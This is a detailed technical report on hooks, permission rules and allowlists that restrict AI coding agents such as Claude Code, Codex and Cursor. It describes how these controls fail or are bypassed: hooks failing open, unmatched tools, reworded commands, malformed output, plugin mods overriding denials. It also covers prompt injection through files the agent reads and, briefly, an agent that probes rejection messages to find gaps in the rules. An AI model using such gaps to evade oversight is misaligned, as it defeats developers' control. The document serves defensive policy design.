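# Lifecycle hooks and approved tool registries as policy controls for AI coding agents

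## How a coding agent acts, and where a rule can be placed

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that turns the model's output into actions. It reads and edits files, runs commands and calls outside services, usually on a developer's own machine. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor. Because the agent normally works under the developer's account, it can delete or publish anything the developer can.

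Organisations that deploy these agents want something narrower, and they mostly use two kinds of control. Hooks are programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work and can stop an action before it happens. Allowlists name the tools, plugins and servers that an agent may use, and the software blocks the rest. Both controls are part of the software around the model, so what they can enforce depends on how an agent acts.

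### One task through the loop

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops. The model only produces text. Everything it does to a computer starts with a tool call, which is text structured as a request for the harness to do something.

In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation (copy of November 2026), a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness sends this to the model together with standing instructions and the definitions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to the shell tool, which runs command-line programs, to run `npm test`. The harness runs the command, three tests fail, and the output goes back to the model. The model next requests the contents of `auth.ts` and its test file. Then it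 requests an edit and a second test run, which passes. Its fourth reply contains only a sentence reporting the fix and no tool call, so the loop ends. Larger jobs chain dozens of calls in the same way.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the harness and the model send each other in Codex. The harness first sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description and its parameters. To call a tool, the model returns a short record with the tool's name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`), the folder to run it in and an identifier. The harness runs the command, adds a second record with the same identifier and the command's output, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

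Two features of this exchange matter for policy. First, the request exists as data before the command runs, so another program can read and refuse it. Second, the result is added as text to the same conversation as the developer's instructions, whether it came from a test runner or a stranger's README file.

When Claude Code denies a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Anyone who writes a rule against one way of doing something should therefore expect the agent to find the others.

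### Whose access rights the tools use

The shell tool has the widest reach because it can start any program that the developer's account can. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness prompts the developer before its file tools go outside the starting folder. But Anthropic points out (November 2026) that a shell command the developer approves can still write anywhere the account can.

Other tools, such as database queries or access to an issue tracker, come from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that use the protocol to offer tools to an agent. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes MCP as an open standard for how applications share context with language models. A local server runs as an ordinary process under the developer's account. A remote server runs on somebody else's machine and acts with whatever credentials the developer or the company has given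 the connection.

The harness may have little control over either kind. In January 2026, the Codex sandbox, a set of limits the operating system puts on a process, covered only Codex's own shell tool. Bolin explains that MCP servers had to enforce their own limits. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) describes how Claude Code loads a skill in stages. At the start of a session, it loads only each skill's name and description into the model's context, using about a hundred tokens per skill. It loads the instructions when the model matches the skill to a task. A skill has no access rights of its own. Its text influences the model, and its scripts run with the rights of the tool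 that starts them, so scripts started by the shell tool have the developer's rights. Normally only a script's output enters the model's context, so a skill's code can run without the model or the developer having read it.

A plugin can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. Developers install plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that Anthropic likens to an app store. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) warns that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. He writes that in August 2026 the marketplace had no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing. Including hooks in plugins is awkward because companies use hooks to restrain agents, but hooks also let outside code run on the machine.

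### Four places for a rule

Many software teams forbid pushing changes to the main branch, the shared version of the code, without review. An organisation that wants its agents to follow this rule can put it in text that the model reads, in a check on each tool call, in the list of tools the agents can use, or somewhere outside the harness.

The easiest place to put a rule is in the text that the model reads. Claude Code loads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md into every session, and "Never push directly to main" is one of the sample lines that Anthropic offers to administrators (documentation copy of June 2026). Anthropic calls the content of such files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. Files of more than 200 lines reduce adherence, and if two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. An administrator can install a central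 copy that developers cannot exclude, which ensures that the model receives the instructions but not that it follows them.

The harness can check each tool call before it runs, either by comparing it with a rule or by passing it to a hook. Suppose that the agent from the earlier example has repaired the tests and, late in a long session, the model requests a push to main. If only the line in CLAUDE.md forbids this, the push goes ahead unless some other permission setting stops it, because the harness does not check requests against that line. With a hook on the shell tool, the harness first passes the command to the hook, which detects the push to main and refuses it. Git never starts, and the model receives the reason as the tool's result. The hook blocks the push whether the model forgot, misread or disregarded the instruction. Destefanis draws the same distinction between hooks and skills,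 noting that the model may defer or skip an instruction in a skill, however firmly it is worded.

Even in this simple case, the decision may depend on a model's judgement, because some Claude Code hooks ask a second model instead of running a fixed program, as Anthropic describes in its hooks guide (November 2026). The harness still runs such a hook each time. A check may also fail to recognise a command. For example, Claude Code has built-in permission rules, and a rule that denies `git push` covers the form of the command that the model usually writes, but not every other way of invoking the same program. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" (November 2026), and refers readers to sandboxing for limits that must hold however the command is worded.

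An administrator can avoid the problem of wording by removing the tool. If they deny the shell tool by its bare name, Claude Code takes it out of the model's context, and the model cannot call it. However, this blocks `npm test` as well as `git push`. This kind of limit suits MCP servers better. A company can allow five servers and refuse the rest, sometimes through a registry, which is a catalogue of servers that the harness can consult. The company would still have to check what the five offer, since a server for a code-hosting site may give the agent another way to change the main branch.

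The last place for a rule is outside the harness. GitHub can protect a branch on its own servers and reject a push no matter which program sent it. For Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub applies the repository's protection rules to the access the user has connected. Anthropic warns (November 2026) that a rule this access can bypass does not block the session's push. If a senior developer is exempt from a rule, an agent using that developer's access is exempt too.

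### Who writes the rules

Rules inside the harness are mostly lines in settings files, which more than one person can write. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads four such files, each with its own scope, and an organisation can add managed settings, which come from an administrator and override the developer's own. Other settings are stored in the project folder and download with the rest of the repository, so the repository's author has written part of the agent's configuration.

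The usual safeguard against this is workspace trust, in which the harness asks the user to confirm that a folder's own configuration may take effect. According to Snowflake's *Security* page, the data company's agent CoCo Desktop keeps hooks, MCP servers, project skills, instruction files and file access off until the user agrees. One confirmation can therefore enable a lot at once. *TrustFall* (2026), published in May by the security firm Adversa AI, reported that four command-line agents, including Claude Code, started the MCP servers defined in a repository without a sandbox as soon as the developer accepted the trust prompt.

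### Three requirements for an enforcement point

Computer security has an old standard for judging a mechanism of this kind. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that no commercial system could do this safely. The designers had assumed a benign environment, and their controls existed "to contain accidents or errors". The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

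- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

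Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while working on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) sets an even stricter requirement on size, that the mechanism be small enough to prove correct.

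The harness of a coding agent sits roughly where a reference monitor would, between a program that nobody fully trusts and the things it wants to reach. The comparison is imperfect because a hook or permission rule examines a request beforehand, while Anderson's monitor examines each access as it happens. A single approved shell command can start a script that opens a thousand files, and the harness has no tool call to check for any of them. Anthropic acknowledges that its file rules do not apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. Later sections test hooks, allowlists and the settings behind them against the three requirements.

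### Whom a policy may have to withstand

Anderson's distinction between accident and malice still matters because a control that contains one may have no effect on the other. For coding agents, there are five parties to consider.

- An agent that errs. It misjudges a path or deletes the wrong folder, with nobody intending harm. Even in the Claude Code mode that skips permission prompts, Anthropic kept a prompt for commands that would delete the whole file system or the home directory, as a "circuit breaker against model error" (copy of May 2026).
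- An agent misled by prompt injection, that is, by text in the material it reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Tool results enter the conversation as text, so any file, web page or error message can carry such instructions. The attacker chooses the requests but has to work through the model's tool calls, where a check can still catch them.
- An agent pursuing its own aim, at odds with the developer's. An erring agent runs into a gap in the rules by chance. This one would look for gaps, and each rejection message would give it some information about where the check lies.
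- A malicious repository or tool supplier. Here the harmful code may sit in a hook, a plugin or an MCP server that the harness starts by itself, with no tool call from the model to inspect. The supplier may also be honest and its systems compromised: Kapner observes that installing a plugin means trusting the developer's entire release pipeline.
- A developer avoiding the rule, perhaps only because it slows the work down. GitHub recommends managed settings, which users cannot override, for its allowlists, and warns that they can get round the alternative, a company registry, by editing configuration files. A hook in the developer's own settings has the same weakness. It can stop a model that has lost track of an instruction, but the developer can delete it.

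## How a hook blocks a tool call

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* (copy of November 2026) includes a worked example of a hook that stops Claude Code from running `rm -rf /tmp/build`. This command would delete the `/tmp/build` folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

### The documented example

A hook's configuration has three levels. The event is the point in the agent's loop at which the hook runs, the matcher restricts the hook to certain tools, and the handler is what the harness then runs. In the example, the event is `PreToolUse`, the matcher is `Bash` (Claude Code's name for its shell tool), and the handler is a script called `block-rm.sh`. The handler's `if` condition, `Bash(rm *)`, limits it to `rm` commands.

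When the model requests `rm -rf /tmp/build`, the following happens:

1. Claude Code raises the `PreToolUse` event before it runs anything.
2. It compares the matcher with the tool's name. Both are `Bash`, so the hook stays in play.
3. It tests the `if` condition against the command. The command starts with `rm`, so Claude Code launches the script. For `npm test` it would have stopped here and saved the time of starting a process.
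4. The script receives a record in JSON, a text format for structured data. Its core is `{"tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": {"command": "rm -rf /tmp/build"}}`. The script extracts the command and searches it for the text `rm -rf`.
5. The script finds the text and prints a JSON record of its own, with `permissionDecision` set to `deny` and a sentence of explanation in `permissionDecisionReason`.
6. Claude Code reads the decision, drops the call and shows the model the reason.

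The script checks only the text of the command, so it blocks this one even though losing a temporary build folder would probably do no harm. It would also block `rm notes.txt && git commit -m "Stop using rm -rf"`, which deletes one file and records a harmless message. And it would miss a deletion command with the options written differently. An advantage of such a crude check is that whoever maintains the policy can run the script on a list of sample commands and see exactly what it will do.

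### How Claude Code selects the hooks to run

A matcher that contains only letters, digits and a few separators must match the tool's name exactly, so `Edit|Write` covers only those two tools. Any other character makes the matcher a regular expression, a search pattern that can match anywhere in the name, so `Edit.*` also covers `NotebookEdit`.

Tools from MCP servers have names that combine the server's name and the tool's, such as `mcp__github__search_repositories`. The matcher `mcp__github__.*` covers every tool on that server. Without the final `.*`, Claude Code looks for a tool named exactly `mcp__github__` and finds none.

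The `if` condition can also test a call's arguments, using the same syntax as permission rules. Claude Code checks each part of a compound shell command separately, so a condition on `git *` matches `npm test && git push`. It also ignores leading variable assignments and checks nested commands. When it cannot determine which commands a line would run, it runs the hook anyway and leaves the decision to the script. Anthropic describes the condition as best-effort and recommends permission rules for a hard allow or deny.

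### What the handler receives

The record that reaches a `PreToolUse` handler contains more than the command. These are the fields most useful for a policy:

| Field | Content |
| :- | :- |
| `hook_event_name` | The event, here `PreToolUse` |
| `tool_name` | The tool that the model wants to use |
| `tool_input` | The arguments. For the shell tool, these include the command and the model's own description of it |
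| `tool_use_id` | An identifier for this call |
| `cwd` | The current working folder |
| `permission_mode` | How the session handles approvals, such as `default` or `bypassPermissions` |
| `session_id` | An identifier for the session |
| `transcript_path` | The location of a file with the conversation so far |
| `agent_id`, `agent_type` | The subagent that made the call, if there is one |
| `mcp_server` | For MCP tools, the server's name and where its definition came from (version 2.1.274 or later) |

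Some of these fields are more dependable than others. For tools that read, write and edit files, Claude Code converts every path to its absolute form before the hook runs, so a relative path or a `~` for the home folder does not bypass a rule about file locations. For MCP tools, Anthropic advises deciding whether to trust a server by the recorded source of its definition, not by its name. The transcript is the least dependable field because Claude Code writes it with a delay, and the most recent messages may be missing when the hook runs.

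### The answers a hook can give

The field `permissionDecision` takes four values:

- `deny` blocks the call and gives the model the reason.
- `ask` sends the call to the developer for confirmation. The prompt shows the reason, with a label for the hook's origin, such as settings or a plugin.
- `allow` skips the permission prompt. The reason goes only to the debug log. A few actions still need approval, including MCP tools whose server marks them as requiring the user's interaction.
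- `defer` ends the turn, so that a program running Claude Code in the background can collect an answer and resume the call later. It works only in non-interactive runs in which the model has requested a single call. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores it.

A hook can also rewrite the call by returning new arguments in `updatedInput`. Cursor's *Hooks* (copy of September 2026) shows Cursor's equivalent with a hook that replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, a stricter command that installs the exact versions recorded for the project. Rewriting suits calls that have an acceptable purpose but need different arguments, and it saves the model a second attempt.

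Claude Code applies permission rules to the rewritten arguments, so a rewrite cannot get a forbidden command past a deny rule. Rewriting can conflict with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews calls in place of the developer. If the classifier reviewed the original call, Claude Code can deny the altered one and let the model submit it again for review. If the model repeats the altered call exactly, the hook runs again and can still deny it, but Claude Code discards any further rewriting, so any call that runs is the one the classifier reviewed.

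Finally, a hook can return no decision. For `rm file.txt`, the example script ends without printing anything, and Claude Code continues with its normal permission checks. The outcome then depends on the session's mode, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions* (copy of May 2026). The default mode prompts the developer before most shell commands, `dontAsk` refuses anything without prior approval, and `bypassPermissions` runs nearly everything.

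A hook that returns no decision therefore does not approve the call. If it did, installing `block-rm.sh` would weaken control by removing the permission prompt for every command the script has no rule about.

A script can also answer through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 means success, and Claude Code applies the printed decision if there is one. Otherwise, it proceeds as if the hook had returned no decision. Code 2 blocks the call, even if the script also printed `allow`, and the model receives whatever the script wrote to its error output. Any other code, including 1, the usual Unix code for failure, normally counts as a fault in the hook, and by default the call goes ahead.

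When a hook exits with code 2, the error message identifies the event, the tool and the command that started the hook, so it usually shows the model where the script is stored as well as why the script blocked the call.

### How several answers combine

When several hooks match one call, for example one each from the company, the project and a plugin, Claude Code runs them in parallel. If their decisions differ, it applies the strictest. From strictest to least strict, the order is `deny`, `defer`, `ask`, `allow` (November 2026). No hook can keep another from starting, so a hook that logs commands still logs those that another hook denies.

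Hooks from different settings files are combined. A developer can add a hook that returns `allow` in their own settings, but it doesn't remove the company's hook or override its `deny`.

The combined answer then meets the permission rules, which Claude Code checks in the order deny, ask, allow. Anthropic describes how the two interact:

| Hooks' answer | Matching permission rule | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
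| `deny` | Allow | Claude Code blocks the call |
| `ask` | Allow | The developer gets a prompt |
| `allow` | Deny | Claude Code blocks the call |
| `allow` | Ask | The developer gets a prompt |
| `allow` | None | The call normally runs without a prompt |
| None | Allow | The call runs without a prompt |
| None | None | The session's permission mode decides |

A hook can tighten the permission rules but cannot override a rule that denies a call or requires a prompt. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's `deny` holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode, because `PreToolUse` hooks run before Claude Code checks the mode.

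Anthropic suggests using this order to reduce prompts, by allowing all shell commands with one permission rule and registering a hook that rejects the few dangerous ones. Because the user is no longer asked to approve shell commands, any dangerous command that the hook fails to recognise will run.

### Events that can block and events that cannot

The November 2026 reference lists 33 events. On 16 of them, exit code 2 can stop or undo something, though what it stops varies a good deal:

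| Event | When it occurs | What a block does |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Stops the call |
| `UserPromptSubmit` | Before the model receives a prompt | Withholds the prompt |
| `Stop` | When the agent is about to finish | Makes it continue working |
| `ConfigChange` | When a settings file changes during a session | Keeps the change from taking effect, except for administrators' policy settings |
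| `PreCompact` | Before Claude Code summarises a long conversation | Prevents the summary |
| `PreModelSwitch` | Before a requested change of model | Keeps the current model |
| `PostToolBatch` | After a group of parallel tool calls | Halts the loop before the next request to the model |

`UserPromptSubmit` runs on what the developer types, and also on scheduled tasks, reports from background subagents and messages from other sessions. OpenAI's Codex page *Hooks* (copy of May 2026) lists scanning for pasted API keys (the passwords that programs use) as one purpose of hooks. In Claude Code, blocking a prompt that contains a key keeps the key from the model, but the text can remain in the transcript and the prompt history on disk.

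Blocking a `Stop` event makes the agent keep working. A team can use this to require passing tests by having the hook run the tests and, if they fail, return a reason to continue. Codex turns that reason into a new prompt. Cursor similarly submits a follow-up message, by default at most five times in a row for each script.

`PermissionRequest` occurs when Claude Code is about to prompt the developer, and a hook can answer on the developer's behalf. Exit code 2 has no effect here, so the hook has to return a denial as JSON. If the session cannot show a prompt and no hook decides, Claude Code denies the call.

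Other events occur too late to prevent the action. `PostToolUse` occurs after the tool has run. A hook can still replace the result before the model reads it, for instance to remove a password from a command's output, but it cannot restore a folder that the command deleted. `FileChanged` covers more than the tool events because it detects a change to a watched file whichever program made it, including a script several steps removed from the tool call. But Claude Code raises this event after the change and does not accept a decision from the hook.

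Many of the remaining events are for logging, setup or adding information to the conversation. For example, an organisation can use `InstructionsLoaded` to record which instruction files a session used, but not to block them.

### Five types of handler

The example uses a script, but Claude Code offers five types of handler (November 2026):

- A command handler runs a program on the developer's machine. The program reads the event's JSON and answers through its output and exit code.
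- An HTTP handler sends the same JSON to a web address, which lets an organisation keep its policy on a central server. The server has to return a success status with a decision in the body. An error status such as "403 Forbidden" does not block the call by default, although it looks like a refusal.
- An MCP tool handler calls a tool on a connected MCP server and reads its text output as it would a script's. Anthropic's example sends the path of each edited file to a security scanner.
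- A prompt handler sends the event to a Claude model, which returns a decision after a single reply.
- An agent handler starts a subagent that can read and search files before deciding. Anthropic labels this type experimental.

By default, command, HTTP and MCP tool handlers time out after 600 seconds on most events, prompt handlers after 30 seconds and agent handlers after 60 seconds.

A command handler can also run in the background while the agent continues. This works for logging, but the handler cannot block the tool call, which does not wait for its result. Codex added the same option in version 0.148.0, in August 2026, and silently ignores any denial or rewrite from a background hook (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*).

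Prompt and agent handlers can apply rules that are hard to write as a program, such as "allow only commands that read data", but they again leave the decision to a model's judgement. The evaluating model also reads text that the agent's model wrote, including the description that accompanies each shell command. That description may be wrong if the agent misunderstood the command, or misleading if prompt injection influenced the agent.

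### Rules that a hook can decide

A hook that runs a fixed program can enforce any rule the program can check using only the call's data, regardless of the model's reasoning. Even if a README file leads the model to treat deleting a folder as a normal part of the build, `block-rm.sh` still receives the same command and denies it.

A hook can enforce many useful rules by checking a tool call's arguments. It can keep the file tools out of a folder, since it receives the absolute path. It can refuse web requests to unapproved sites, since the call includes the address. It can scan a new file for keys before Claude Code writes it, since the full text is one of the arguments.

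Rules about what a command will do are harder to enforce. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration assigns to that name, and the configuration is not part of the call. A hook can inspect files outside the call, however. Cursor gives the example of a Python script that checks the files describing a change before `kubectl apply` changes what is running on a cluster of servers. This check uses more information, but its result is less certain because another process could alter a file between the check and the command.

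A hook can also keep its own records. Another of Cursor's examples stores a count of failures on disk between turns. A hook can therefore enforce a limit such as "three deployments a day", but its author has to maintain the count because the harness does not supply it.

Hooks are poorly suited to enforcing rules about the developer's intentions, such as "delete only what the developer asked to delete". Applying such a rule requires interpreting the conversation, and in Claude Code the hook has only a transcript that may lack the latest messages.

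### Hooks in other products

Other coding agents have adopted much of this design. The table compares Claude Code with Codex, Cursor and the GitHub Copilot SDK, a kit for building programs on Copilot. The SDK entry draws on GitHub's *Use hooks* and *Working with hooks*, the latter of which describes the SDK as a public preview.

| Product | Events | Tool calls covered | Who may define hooks | What a block does |
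| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 33 | All except the tool that ends a conversation | Administrators, users, projects, plugins, skills and subagents | Stops the call and gives the model the reason |
| Codex (May to August 2026) | 12 | Simple shell commands, file edits and MCP tools, but not web search | Administrators, users, trusted projects and plugins. The user must approve each hook that an administrator did not supply | Stops the call and returns an error to the model |
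| Cursor (September 2026) | 21, including two for inline code completion | All types, with extra events for shell commands, MCP tools and file reading | Administrators, teams, trusted projects, users and plugins | Stops the call, with separate messages for the user and the agent |
| GitHub Copilot SDK | Session start and end, submitted prompts, before and after a tool, errors | Tool calls in a session created with the SDK | The developer of the program that creates the session | Depends on what the program's function returns |

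Codex's narrower coverage matters most for policy. In May 2026, OpenAI warned that hooks did not yet intercept every shell call because they only partly covered a newer mechanism for running commands. It called `PreToolUse` a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, since Codex could often do equivalent work through another tool. Such a check does not meet Anderson's requirement that it always be invoked.

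In May, Codex ran only command handlers. In August, version 0.148.0 added MCP tool handlers, and version 0.150.0 added an event for turns that the user interrupts. Hooks for this event can only do cleanup, for at most three seconds, and cannot influence the agent (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0*). Version 0.151.0 then let extensions inspect and replace MCP tool results before the model receives them. These extensions are compiled into Codex's own process, whereas ordinary hooks run as separate programs.

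Published accounts of Codex disagree on two points. According to OpenAI's page from May, hooks are on by default and one hook cannot keep another from starting. Vaughan, writing in August, says they are off by default and that a denial stops later handlers in the same group. OpenAI is the more direct source, but its page is older. An administrator can set `hooks = true` in the managed configuration to avoid relying on the default. Since it is unclear whether one hook can stop another, it is safer to write hooks that don't depend on each other.

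Cursor runs every matching hook and, when their answers conflict, follows the one from the highest-ranked source, in the order enterprise, team, project, user. As worded, this rule could let an enterprise hook's `allow` override a project hook's `deny`, whereas in Claude Code the denial would win. Hook coverage is also narrower for Cursor's cloud agents, which do not load hooks from a user's home folder and lack the dedicated events for MCP tools.

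OpenCode, an open-source agent, defines hooks as functions inside a plugin, with names such as `tool.execute.before`, rather than in a settings file. Hugging Face's *Context Course documentation* summarises this approach as "everything is code". The agent Pi also defines hooks in code, using TypeScript or JavaScript extensions. A script that communicates through JSON and exit codes needs a wrapper to work in either agent.

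Teams can share hook scripts between Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but the same answer can have different effects in each. Hugging Face's *Hook Events and the Agent Lifecycle* (copy of June 2026) points out that Codex's events deliberately resemble Claude Code's, which makes sharing easier, and Cursor can load Claude Code hooks directly. If a `PreToolUse` hook returns `ask`, Claude Code prompts the developer. As of May 2026, Codex reported an error and still ran the tool call. Cursor accepted the value in September but did not enforce it for this event, though it treated `ask` as a denial when the agent was about to start a subagent.

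In the Cursor forum post *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, ragnoroct complained that only `deny` meaningfully changed what ran, because `allow` and `ask` did not override the editor's stored allowlists. A team that wants one policy script for all three products should therefore have the script return either a denial or nothing, and leave prompts to each product's own permission settings.

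## When a hook does not block the action

*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Claude Code in which agents write software for mobile phone networks and test it on real radio equipment. Hooks inspect each action before it reaches the equipment, and the paper calls them a "non-bypassable policy plane", meaning a control that an agent cannot get around.

The vendors of Claude Code and Cursor both document cases in which a tool call goes ahead without a policy decision. The hook may break, never run on the tool in question, or misread the command. These cases contradict the claim in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) that the call waits for the policy decision in every framework it covers, including these two. The paper correctly explains that the software around the model runs the hook, so a prompt injection that persuades the model to request a tool call does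 not skip the check.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which describes a policy check for MCP tools, claims only that the agent cannot bypass the policy "on the covered path". The product and its settings determine how much that path covers and what happens when the check breaks.

### When the hook itself breaks

In Claude Code, when a hook breaks, it normally fails open, so the call goes ahead as if the hook had no objection. From version 2.1.295, hook authors can change this by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. The table shows what Anthropic documents for a `PreToolUse` hook (November 2026).

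| What happens to the hook | Default result | Result with `onFailure: "block"` |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The script is missing or cannot start | The call proceeds | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script crashes with exit code 1 and prints no decision | The call proceeds | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script exits with code 1 but prints a valid decision | Claude Code follows the printed decision | Claude Code blocks the call |
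| The script exits with code 0 but prints malformed JSON | The call proceeds | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The hook reaches its time limit | The call proceeds | Claude Code blocks the call |
| A policy server is unreachable or returns an error status | The call proceeds | Claude Code blocks the call |
| The script exits with code 0 and prints plain text | The call proceeds | The call proceeds |

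A tool call that a hook does not block still goes through the normal permission checks. But if a team has allowed all shell commands and relies on a hook to reject the dangerous ones, nothing in the harness stops a dangerous command when that hook breaks.

Claude Code reports most of these faults with a short error notice in the transcript. Anthropic advises watching for the notice the first time a policy hook should run, because a hook with a mistyped path never runs. In an unattended session, however, the notice may go unread.

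Failing open makes sense for many hooks. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a framework for scientific agents that logs and suppresses hook errors so that a faulty hook does not end a long run. If a hook only formats code or sends a notification, losing it for an hour does little harm. Losing a policy hook, however, removes a restriction. Failing closed can also cause problems, because a broken hook on the shell tool would block every shell command, including those the agent might need to repair the hook.

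### Limits of `onFailure`

The setting has no effect on `Stop`, `SubagentStop`, `TaskCompleted` and `TeammateIdle` hooks. A block on these events sends the agent back to work, and Anthropic reasons that the model cannot repair a hook that will not run. If a team uses a `Stop` hook to require passing tests and the hook breaks, the agent can finish without passing the tests. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* (November 2026), Claude Code also overrides a working `Stop` hook after it has blocked eight times in a row with no tool call in between. The user can raise that limit.

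The setting also has no effect on hooks that run in the background, and Anthropic offers it only for command and HTTP handlers. If a policy hook instead calls a tool on an MCP server, and the server is disconnected or returns an error, the agent's original call proceeds.

The default varies between setups. On Windows machines without Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell, a failed `PreToolUse` script can block the call even if `onFailure` is not set. Installing Git for Windows later can make the same hook let the call through when it fails. Callback hooks written with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building programs on Claude Code, block the call when they time out. An organisation that wants the same behaviour on every machine should set `onFailure` explicitly.

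Some faults do not count as failures, so `onFailure` cannot catch them. Claude Code reads a script's output as JSON only if it starts with an opening brace. On some machines, the shell's start-up file prints a greeting first, so Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the denial in it. It also ignores a decision that the script puts at the wrong level of the JSON. In both cases the script exits with code 0, so the transcript shows no error. A script may also leave its decision to a background process and exit. If that process prints its denial after Claude Code has stopped reading, the denial has no effect.

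Anthropic's example script `block-rm.sh` has a weakness of this kind. It uses a separate program, `jq`, to extract the command from the record it receives. Without `jq`, the script searches an empty string, finds no `rm -rf` and exits with code 0, as it would for a harmless command. Anthropic tells readers to install `jq` before trying the example. A sturdier script would exit with an error code at the first step that fails, and `onFailure: "block"` could then turn that error into a refusal. If a script only refuses calls, using exit code 2 also avoids the problem of unreadable output.

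Plugins for Claude Code can include mods, JavaScript functions that run inside Claude Code's own process. Anthropic warns that a mod can approve a call that a `PreToolUse` hook has blocked. This can happen on machines that have neither managed settings nor a managed list of MCP servers, in sessions that do not use a Team or Enterprise login. The risk mostly concerns individual developers, but a company that distributes its hooks only through repositories could also be exposed.

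### Failures in Cursor and Codex

Cursor also fails open by default. In September 2026, Cursor documented that any exit code other than 0 or 2 lets the action proceed. Its `failClosed` option blocks the action after a crash, a timeout or invalid JSON, but only if the hook's author turns it on. Two reports on Cursor's user forum describe hook failures.

In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user of Cursor 2.5.17 described a hook that blocked a plain `git push` but allowed a longer command containing the same push. The script copied the command's text into its JSON response without escaping special characters. Quotation marks and line breaks in the longer command made the response invalid, so Cursor discarded the denial and ran the push without a warning. Whether the check worked therefore depended on how the model wrote the command.

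The user solved the problem by building the answer with a JSON encoder, which escapes such characters. A Cursor staff member agreed that failing open is the wrong default for security hooks and passed the report to the team. No one in the thread mentions a fix, and failing open was still the default in September. People who write policy hooks therefore have to turn on `failClosed` themselves.

The second report, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, concerns version 2026.08.11 of Cursor's command-line program on Windows. The user had already turned on `failClosed` for hooks that should have kept the agent out of a folder, but the agent still read files there. The hook script denied access when run by hand on a sample request. The user concluded that Cursor had never started the hook.

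Staff found a different cause. On Windows, Cursor put a byte-order mark (an invisible character that some programs place at the start of a text) before the JSON it sent to the script. The script could not parse the request, and its error handling returned `allow`. Because this was a valid response, it did not trigger `failClosed`. The user confirmed that removing the mark before parsing solved the problem. Staff called it a known issue and could not say when Cursor would fix it.

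In Codex, a hook that returns an unsupported field can fail to block a tool call, just as a crashed hook can. In Claude Code, a hook can stop the agent altogether by returning `continue: false`. OpenAI documented in May 2026 that Codex did not support this field for `PreToolUse` and instead marked the hook as failed, reported the error and continued the tool call. But for `PermissionRequest`, Codex failed closed if a hook returned certain fields reserved for future use.

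### Tools that the hook does not cover

Even a correctly written hook cannot affect a tool call it never runs on. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes finding such a gap by accident. He wanted Bob Shell, a coding agent, to change the source code and tests of a small Java application but not its configuration, so he attached a hook to the `write_file` tool to check the path of each edit. The agent made the requested changes and the test passed. When Eisele reviewed the tool calls, he found that neither edit had gone through the hook, because the agent had used another tool, `apply_diff`.

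The edits were within policy, so no harm resulted. Eisele extended the matcher to four editing tools, and the hook then blocked a legitimate edit. His script looked for the arguments under the documented field name, didn't find them, and blocked the call. He rewrote it to accept several field names. He noticed the field-name mistake at once because the hook failed closed and stopped his work. The narrow matcher had produced a normal-looking session, and he might never have noticed it.

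Claude Code has several similar traps, in which a hook looks correct in the settings but does not run or does not match:

- Matchers are case-sensitive, so `bash` does not match the tool `Bash`.
- An MCP server that comes with a plugin has a longer name. For a server called `db` in the plugin `my-plugin`, the tool `query` becomes `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query`, and a matcher for `mcp__db__.*` misses it. If a team moves a server into a plugin, its old rules for that server stop working.
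- On Windows, the agent may use a separate PowerShell tool. Without Git Bash there is no `Bash` tool at all, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. Anthropic recommends matching `Bash|PowerShell`.
- Windows paths arrive with backslashes. A script that looks for `/src/` finds no match, and the call proceeds.
- An `if` condition works only on tool events. On any other event, it keeps the hook from running.
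- A prompt handler on `PermissionRequest` cannot deny anything, because Claude Code ignores its refusal. On the same event, Claude Code skips agent handlers entirely.

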